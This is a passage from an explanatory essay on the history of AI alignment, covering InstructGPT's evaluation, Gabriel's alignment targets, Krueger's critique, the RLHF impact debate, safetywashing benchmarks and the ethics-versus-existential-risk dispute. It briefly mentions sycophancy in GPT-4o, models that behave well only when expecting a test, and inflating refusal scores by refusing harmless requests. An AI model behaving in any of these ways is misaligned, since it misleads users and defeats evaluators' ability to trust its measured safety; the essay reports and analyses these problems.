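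Most of the judges had also provided the preferences used to train the model. Relying on them alone would have been a serious weakness, but Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group who had produced no training data, and that group's preferences were similar.

The results on toxic language and bias were much weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because its training had also made it better at following harmful instructions.

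Ouyang and colleagues tested for bias with pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of the person described. An unbiased model should assign both sentences the same probability. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, and asking it to be respectful made its score worse, apparently because it then favored one sentence more strongly, whether or not that sentence followed a stereotype. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, found that gender bias after RLHF closely followed the bias of the underlying model. Later experiments found that prejudice against a dialect also persisted after such training.

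### Three aims under one word

OpenAI tested InstructGPT for bias because it had broadened its definition of alignment. Ouyang and colleagues counted as a user's intention not only what the user asks for but also "implicit intentions", for example that the model should tell the truth and avoid bias, toxic language and other harms. They took their criteria from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, partly because the three words are easy to remember.

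In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set fairness aside as a separate matter. Six years later OpenAI tried to use a single training run to make a model follow instructions, protect third parties and avoid stereotypes. The phrase "implicit intentions" obscures the conflict between these aims, since a user who asks for a racist joke does not want an unbiased one. OpenAI had to rank the aims, and it had contractors put helpfulness first when producing the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model would usually follow an instruction even if doing so could cause harm.

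OpenAI's researchers were also open about whose preferences the model had learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They followed instructions written by the researchers. The customers who supplied the prompts came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so the reward model's training data usually did not show whether other contractors shared that preference.

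### Aligned to what?

Ouyang and colleagues cited a philosopher, Gabriel (2020), who had asked this question in general terms. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* divided alignment into a technical part, how to put values or principles into a machine, and a normative part, which ones to choose. Gabriel then compared six possible targets for alignment. The table applies them to an invented case in which a man tells his AI assistant to move all his money into his betting account.

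| Target | What the assistant does | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Moves everything, including the rent | People rarely want exactly what they literally say |
| Expressed intentions | Moves what he meant, his spare cash | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Tops up the account every night, because he always bets | People choose things that harm them, and those who have had little learn to want little |
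| Informed preferences | Bets what he would bet if he knew the odds and reasoned well | Someone well informed and rational may still want to hurt himself or others |
| Interests | Steers him away from gambling | What is good for one person may wrong another |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to, perhaps leaving him free to bet his own money but not his children's | Which values, and who chooses them? |

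Gabriel favoured the last target because moral principles can combine the others, for example by letting people direct a system as they wish unless someone else would be harmed. But he did not think the task was to find the true morality and program it in. Reasonable people would still disagree, and the result would impose some people's views on everyone else. He turned instead to political philosophy for fair ways of choosing principles:

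- One is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, though the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things and give a machine little guidance on what to do.
- Another is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thought they would want safe AI and human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off.
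- A third is to combine people's views by voting or calculation. Here theorems going back to Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow show that every consistent method breaks some condition that seems very reasonable.

This brought alignment close to the concerns of AI ethics. Gabriel used criticism of American parole software, citing Chouldechova, as an example of judging a system by a society's own principles of justice. He also challenged the division of labour that Soares had proposed, in which philosophers choose the goal and engineers work out how to reach it. Reinforcement learning maximizes a total, which suits utilitarianism, but it is less clear how to make such a system respect a right even when violating it would increase the total. If the method limits which values a machine can have, researchers must choose the values before they finish the engineering.

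Gabriel's question has been hard to answer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticized his definition of values as too vague to put into practice, and proposed asking people which criteria they consider for their own sake when making a choice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) found that developers still relied heavily on preferences. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), research on RLHF has focused more on the optimization algorithm than on the choice of objectives and data, although that choice does more to determine what a model is aligned to.

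### Krueger on the confusions that followed

Krueger's post describes how machine learning researchers had dismissed alignment problems as nonsense until GPT-3 made those problems central to their work almost overnight. But many of the newcomers used "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, whereas it had previously meant getting them to *want* to do it. A model can fail to do what people want just because it lacks the knowledge.

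Krueger lists five confusions that he considers the biggest problems with how people use the word "alignment". One is between intent alignment and value alignment. A translation app only has to translate when asked, but an agent that acts on its own initiative, with power that people may be unable to take back, needs to understand their values much more closely, though nobody knows how closely. When a researcher calls a model "pretty aligned", the evidence usually concerns tasks like translation. Even Krueger's definition of intent alignment, "the AI behaves as intended", can blur the distinction, because it is looser than Christiano's, which concerns what the system is trying to do. A paper at the ICML conference in 2026 went further and distinguished three concepts of alignment.

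Another distinction is between alignment and assurance, which means establishing with evidence that a system is aligned. Developers train models by rewarding good outputs, but they cannot easily tell what a model has learned to pursue. Krueger concludes that when a company calls its model aligned, this means only that the model seems aligned to the company.

The InstructGPT results support his point. The contractors' 85% preference is good evidence about answers they could read and judge, on the sort of prompt that customers sent, but little evidence of what the model would do where nobody could check. Anthropic's researchers expressed the same worry in 2022, that their techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface".

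Krueger also objects to treating alignment as all or nothing, to suggesting that current methods will work on superintelligent systems, and to assuming that solving alignment would be enough to prevent catastrophe. An aligned AI could still serve a company that cares only about profit, and he calls such problems critically important. He thinks all five confusions make the situation look better than it is.

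### Was RLHF alignment research or product development?

RLHF made language models easier to sell, and some people who feared advanced AI regretted that. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

Christiano's best argument for working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was that researchers need to get the simple method working before they can study how it fails. The simplest plan for aligning a powerful system is to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. This may go wrong when people cannot tell good actions from bad, but few researchers would take that worry seriously if nobody had built such a system. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from costly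 human feedback. Christiano thought the commercial effect of his work was small, because training on examples of good dialogue worked nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the opposing case in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought in about $10 billion of extra investment. In his view, people worried about AI had removed the main obstacle to selling it. He later took the hostile replies of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a sign that a product without RLHF was not commercially viable, though he was guessing about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano thought ChatGPT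 succeeded more because it was conversational and easy to access, and because the public had not noticed how good the models already were.

Christiano's and Habryka's views ended up closer than they began. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2–5% in total AI investment. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. These are guesses, but InstructGPT's results offer some evidence on whether imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. Contractors preferred the RLHF version to the one trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. Their preferences don't measure sales, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two methods work nearly equally well.

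Christiano also wrote that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that research should address failures that matter. By that standard, using RLHF to find out when models mislead their raters is alignment research, while making a chatbot's style more pleasing is product development. Its use has since shifted towards products. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that companies now use such training for many more goals than the one that inspired it. It also describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised a user who felt like "a god" and "a prophet". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already argued that some of the method's problems are fundamental, including the choice of whose values to encode.

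Christiano does not consider the method a solution. In November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### Safetywashing

If the same training makes a model both more useful and more "aligned", a company can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen by checking whether models that are more capable overall also score higher on safety benchmarks (standard tests).

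They first needed a single number for general capability. They took 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and rescaled the scores so that each test had mean 0 and variance 1. If z_ij is the rescaled score of model i on test j, the model's capability score is

C_i = Σ_j w_j z_ij.

The weights w_j, whose squares add up to 1, spread the models out as widely as possible. This is the first principal component, and it captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Ren and colleagues then arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer, and compared the models' ranking on each one with their ranking by C.

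| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Robustness to misleading text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Bias, in questions with no clear answer | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
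| Resistance to prompts that bypass safeguards | Three tests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this measure, the alignment benchmarks were hardly distinct from capability tests. More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues estimated that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

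The choice of formula alone can create the link. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds a second term to calibration error. For a model with constant accuracy p, that term is p(1 − p). A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The added term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the other, and lower scores are better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

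Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should mean work on goals that researchers can empirically separate from general capability, and that every new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. They called alignment theory a counterproductive guide for machine learning safety. But they were just as distrustful of purely verbal arguments against alignment research, such as the claim that it is "business alignment", which only makes models better at tasks like summarizing and writing code.

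The criticism of the benchmarks is convincing, but it doesn't show that alignment training achieves nothing beyond capability. The correlations in the table compare chat models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions. In the InstructGPT study, contractors preferred the answers of a small tuned model to those of a much larger model without the tuning. Ren and colleagues considered the obvious safeguard, comparing safety methods on one fixed model, but thought researchers would not keep to it once a benchmark became popular. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important, but the correlation suggests that it will probably improve anyway, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere.

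### Later tests of the benchmarks

Studies since 2024 have supported the warning but complicated the remedy. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its general capability. It measured general capability using ratings from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had listed as an alignment benchmark a year earlier.

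*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest follow-up, covered 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks under the same label. One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model, although it mostly reflects something other than the prejudice a fairness researcher would want to know about.

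They also caution that weak agreement between two tests of "bias" doesn't necessarily mean that either is bad, because the word may cover several different things. The scoring method also mattered, and sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a subject did.

Small samples can also mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, including one in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The ability to recognize harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across their first nine models, but only 0.16 across twenty. A program that always answered "unsafe" got a higher headline score on this test than five of 21 models. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is also modest, though their strongest correlations are unlikely to disappear in a larger sample.

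A benchmark that is independent of capability may not measure safety either. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found the same trade-off among 134 models, and also found that three separate abilities were needed to explain the results of eight safety benchmarks. A developer can therefore raise a model's refusal score by making it refuse more requests of every kind, without making it more capable or better at judging what is dangerous.

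## Reconciliation attempts and open conflict, 2018 to 2023

Some researchers were separating alignment from robustness while others argued about whether anyone should study future AI at all. By 2018, Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars had become a persistent complaint. Several academics tried to reconcile the two sides, but by 2023 well-known people on both were attacking each other in public.

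### "Near-term" and "long-term" concerns

Seth Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists wanted attention to go to existing AI and its immediate successors, while futurists wanted it on radically transformative AI that might come later. Baum cited Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, as a typical presentist. She had written in The New York Times in 2016 that worry about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and one of her examples came from ProPublica's work on COMPAS.

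Many futurists started from the principle that all human lives count equally. If the principle covers people not yet born, who could greatly outnumber the living, even a small chance that AI will end human history outweighs almost everything else. Baum found it ironic that this principle, which opponents of racial bias also rely on, led futurists to treat racial bias as a minor matter.

He proposed a different dividing line, between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for its effects on society. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could work together to persuade other AI researchers to care too. This is sensible, but it does not help a funder with one grant choose between work on parole software and work on superintelligence.

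Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave each side a self-interested reason to listen to the other in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). Policies and collaborations formed around today's problems could shape what happens later, so people worried about the distant future should want a say in them. People working on today's problems could benefit from the other side's forecasting. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) applied the legal theory concept of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, a fairness researcher and someone who fears extinction might both want companies to let outsiders test their models.

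Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term", finding that writers used them for four separate things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The table applies these four dimensions to three cases.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
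| COMPAS wrongly rates a defendant high risk | Existing AI | Immediate | Well documented | Severe for the people affected |
| Today's data gathering permanently changes what people expect to keep private | Existing AI | Decades away | Plausible but hard to measure | Affects most of society |
| People lose control of AI | Much more advanced AI | Possibly permanent | Disputed | Could include extinction |

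Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected cases like the second because they fit neither label. The labels also led people to answer arguments that nobody had made. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

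Clearer labels would have prevented that exchange but not ended the quarrel. The best-understood harms are rarely the most extreme, so researchers often have to choose which to focus on. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that this tension was a central cause of the divide.

### Critch's scores

In November 2020 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, compared the research areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). He scored each area out of 10 for how helpful further work in it would be in preventing risks as serious as human extinction. He called this aim "existential safety" and distinguished it from alignment, which he defined as getting a system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. He also scored how much a researcher with his concerns would learn from each area, and how neglected it was, meaning how far its technical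 progress fell short of what he thought necessary. He called all the scores "entirely subjective".

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distribution shift | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (theory of rational agents) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
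| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Critch rated fairness and accountability, two of the three subjects in the FAccT conference's name, far above preference learning, which is the basis of RLHF. He judged them entirely by the futurists' own standard.

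Critch's reasons concern who will use the research. Companies need reliable products and already pay for robustness, so he thought progress on it would mostly help them release AI sooner. He expected preference learning to help them sell things to people. He also said that alignment research in general would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties about them.

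The high-scoring areas help people govern AI. Interpretability research, which makes a system's reasoning understandable to people, helps developers avoid misjudging what they have built and might let rival countries check each other's systems. Fairness research gets computer scientists used to thinking about values that serve a whole society, including the idea that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without asking people first. Critch also argued that governments rarely demand what companies can call impossible, and that researchers remove this excuse when they publish a working method for meeting a demand.

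He compared the accountability of technology companies with that of drug companies. A firm that wants to make synthetic viruses needs authorization, safety protocols and outside audits, even if it never plans to release them. In 2020, technology companies faced none of these requirements if they wanted to build a dangerous algorithm in their own laboratories.

Critch's arithmetic shows why he worried about society as a whole more than about any single system. Suppose AI systems perform a million operations, any of which could cause a disaster. If each is safe with probability p, independently of the others, a 55% chance that all of them are safe requires

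p^1,000,000 = 0.55, so p ≈ 99.99994%.

Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, starting with robustness. Critch assumed that a company releases a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable product. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. To illustrate the difference, suppose a product scores 4 for reliability and 3 for speed, each score rises by 1 a year, and new research immediately adds 1 to reliability.

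- If the company waits for a reliability of 6, the research cuts the wait from two years to one, and reliability on release is 6 either way.
- If it waits for a total of 10, the research cuts the wait from 18 months to a year, and reliability on release rises from 5.5 to 6.

Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that the first model is roughly right. Neither of them offered data.

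Christiano also defended alignment research, arguing that AI systems might competently do things nobody wants, and that this would happen less often if developers could control what their systems are trying to do. He added that aligned systems could help people run firms, governments and negotiations. Critch answered that giving every person and company a powerful, obedient assistant does not make society better able to survive, and could intensify conflict between them. He expected more of the existential risk to come from such interactions than from systems that disobey their users. Christiano agreed that improving institutions was among the most important things anyone could do, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

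Another commenter, Daniel Filan, pointed out that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless. For example, established firms sometimes capture their regulator and use it to keep out competitors. This is a gap in Critch's argument, which supports accountability research in general more convincingly than any particular rule.

With more than three years left until 2030, Critch's forecasts look more accurate about which research areas would become popular than about how much technical progress they would make. He predicted that preference learning would take off, and RLHF became a standard way to train chatbots soon afterwards. But he defined neglect by technical progress, and a neglect score of 0 for preference learning is hard to defend while such training still produces sycophancy. A score of 1 for robustness also looks too low, since some models in 2026 changed their ranking of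 job applicants because of a résumé's layout. Interpretability has attracted the commercial interest he expected, but developers still cannot easily tell what a model has learned to pursue, so the field would need very fast progress to reach a 2. His more cautious forecast for accountability, a fall from 7 to 5, seems about right.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

Two weeks after Critch's post, Timnit Gebru lost her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team. She had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which appeared at FAccT in March 2021, asked whether language models could be too big.

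They argued that training large models uses a lot of energy, while the people most exposed to climate change, such as residents of the Maldives, gain little from a model that mainly serves English speakers. They also argued that collecting more text from the internet does not make a dataset representative. OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training text from pages linked on Reddit, and surveys found that about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men and a similar share were under 30. Adding more of such text does not make it more representative of everyone else, and the collection soon becomes too large for anyone to document.

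"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its description of a language model as a system that stitches words together based on how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Bender and her co-authors also warned that because readers assume fluent text has a mind behind it, they may trust it when they shouldn't. Models have since become much more capable than the word "parrot" suggests, but the objections about energy, data and misplaced trust don't depend on that comparison.

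Google managers told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the employees' names, and the company said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru said she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met her conditions for complying. Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it fired her. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Google dismissed Mitchell two months later.

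For many people in AI ethics, this showed that companies could not be trusted to pay for research critical of their own products. It should have worried alignment researchers just as much, since many of them also worked for AI companies and might one day have to report that a profitable model was dangerous.

In an August 2022 Vox article, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the divide as one between two factions. She called alignment the problem of AI bias "writ (terrifyingly) large" and thought the hostility between the factions unnecessary. She wrote that climate scientists who study today's heatwaves do not condemn colleagues who study worst cases. The comparison is imperfect. Both groups of climate scientists accept much the same physics, and cutting emissions helps with both problems. In AI, people disagree about whether the worst case is possible at all, and making hiring software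 treat men and women equally would do little to prevent it.

### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the open letter of 2015, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The letter asked whether to develop minds that might eventually replace humans, and its first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots".

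The four authors published a reply within days. They objected to their work being used to support a letter about "powerful digital minds", and wrote that it was dangerous to be distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They were concerned about harms from companies that exploited workers, took other people's data, flooded the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media.

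The two documents had more in common than their tone suggests. The pause letter also asked for labels on synthetic media, audits, and legal liability. This was close to an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measures for different reasons. Neither side treated it as one, and the leading laboratories did not pause.

In May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence, which asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher described some members of the AI ethics community as outraged by the attention to existential risk, and named Gebru, Bender, Safiya Noble, Meredith Whittaker and Deborah Raji among the critics of the two letters. The journal *Nature* told its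 readers in June to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. (Well-known people writing for the public are a poor guide to how often researchers attack the other field in their papers.)

A more careful criticism appeared in *Science* in July. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, asked on whose terms AI would be made safe. They argued that a technical solution to alignment would not be enough, because a few companies could control the aligned system and use it for their own ends. They wanted a sociotechnical approach to safety that involved a much wider range of people. Their argument did not depend on dismissing the risk of catastrophe, unlike that of Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots". Krueger later wrote something similar from the alignment side.

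### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and attacked the beliefs behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four hope technology will transform human beings or spread intelligence through space. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money, and longtermists give great weight to future generations.

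Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They believe that the movement to build AGI has kept many of the same discriminatory attitudes, and that its talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety protocols. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, presents their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal.

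James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the TESCREAL idea resembled a conspiracy theory and omitted left-wing believers in radical technology. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questioned whether the label explains anything about the people it covers. The obvious difficulty is that these people disagree about the most important decision, whether to build advanced AI. In March 2023 Yudkowsky, who fits any version of the label, wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down the development of advanced AI, while others in the same circles were raising billions of dollars to build it.

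The critique has some merit as history. Several of these movements shared members, donors and vocabulary, and fear of AGI did lead some people to try to build it first. The critique is much weaker as an argument about risk. Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would have reason to resist being switched off does not depend on what people in these movements believed about eugenics. The recommendation to build narrow tools also has support among the critique's likely opponents, such as Yampolskiy, who had also wanted a way to stop research into general AI.

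### The distraction argument

Most of the attacks of 2023 relied on the distraction argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the argument into premises, drawing on articles and interviews by its supporters:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn the public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on AI that does not yet exist.
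2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in a year, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and could also explain why more people began to worry. They add that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the extinction statement along with the executives. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they are not neutral.

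However, they deal with investment too quickly. People worried about advanced AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Habryka, who shares that worry, blamed his own side for helping to make ChatGPT possible. History supports the first part of premise 1 better than the newspaper articles of 2023 do.

Premise 2 holds only if attention is scarce. In an invented example, a newspaper prints 90 stories a month about present harms and 10 about extinction, and then a wave of interest in AI raises both to 100. The share about present harms falls from 90% to 50%, but readers see more of these stories. But if a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings, each day on extinction leaves one fewer for anything else. Distraction is therefore more likely where time or money is fixed.

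The best experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), studied the public. They were three online studies run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the three sets would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

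Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was statistically uncertain. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

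One result did fit the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). The larger third study found no such difference, so the result may well have been due to chance.

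These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses. They cannot show the effect of years of such headlines, and participants did not have to choose between dangers because they could rate every one 9 out of 10. The experiments also do not measure what foundations fund or what legislators put on their agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

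Foundation grants provide a little evidence about funding. In August 2023, after both letters, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organization, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mainly on present harms. Funding therefore did not suddenly collapse, but the grants do not show what the foundations would have given if nobody had been talking about extinction. Governments' actions after their November 2023 summit are a better test of the claim about politicians.

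### The charge that ethics neglects future systems

People worried about catastrophe make a charge of their own, which can be set out in the same way:

1. AI far more capable than today's may arrive soon enough for research done now to affect it.
2. Such AI could cause a catastrophe that fixing today's systems would not prevent.
3. AI ethics researchers mostly ignore this danger, and some discourage others from studying it.
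4. So AI ethics neglects a danger that it should take seriously.

The first premise was the hardest to defend when Ng made his joke in 2015, but AI has since improved so quickly that this premise is now the easiest. "Too early to think about" is no longer a good reason to ignore the next generation of systems.

Critics usually attack the second premise. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" because a superintelligent system would run into many physical limits, and researchers would have several natural checkpoints at which to reduce the danger by solving more immediate problems. The checkpoints are a good reason not to panic, but they help only if people can detect a problem when they reach one, and a system that behaves well because it expects a test would pass. Catastrophe also does not require a rogue system. Swoboda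 and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a drug-discovery AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. A one in a thousand chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to an expected 8 million deaths. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, but that figure is a guess about something that has never happened. Any imagined catastrophe also looks urgent by this reasoning if it is large enough, so the argument needs some reason to think that the probability is not negligible and that research can reduce it. The argument does show that calling a danger "speculative" is not enough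 to dismiss it.

The third premise is about half right. *Nature* and *Noema* told people to put extinction aside, and "Stochastic Parrots" does not discuss a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. But "Stochastic Parrots" was not ignoring the future, since it warned about ever larger language models well before ChatGPT made them widely used. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but object that talk of superintelligence weakens practical governance.

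Researchers can also specialize in one kind of harm without neglecting others. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that someone may work on present injustice because they believe the worst-off people come first, however likely a catastrophe is. That person is no more obliged to work on superintelligence than an alignment researcher is to work on parole software. The charge of neglect is stronger against people who tell governments and funders to leave superintelligence alone, just as the distraction argument is stronger against those who call present harms trivial.

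How much the neglect matters depends on which parts of AI ethics would still work on more capable systems. An audit like Gender Shades compares errors between groups, so it would miss a system that deceives all its users equally. Rules that let outsiders inspect a company's models and make the company responsible for the damage they cause would help with both problems, which is roughly why Critch gave accountability an 8.

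## Governments and companies decide what counts as safety, 2023 to 2026

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, a few months after the open letters, when discussion of extinction was at its peak. The institute it founded that month planned to test AI models for bias. This is evidence against the distraction argument, by which politicians who take up the risk of extinction should neglect present harms. Ministers dropped bias from the institute's work fifteen months later, but the reasons they gave had nothing to do with extinction.

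### Britain's institute drops the word "safety"

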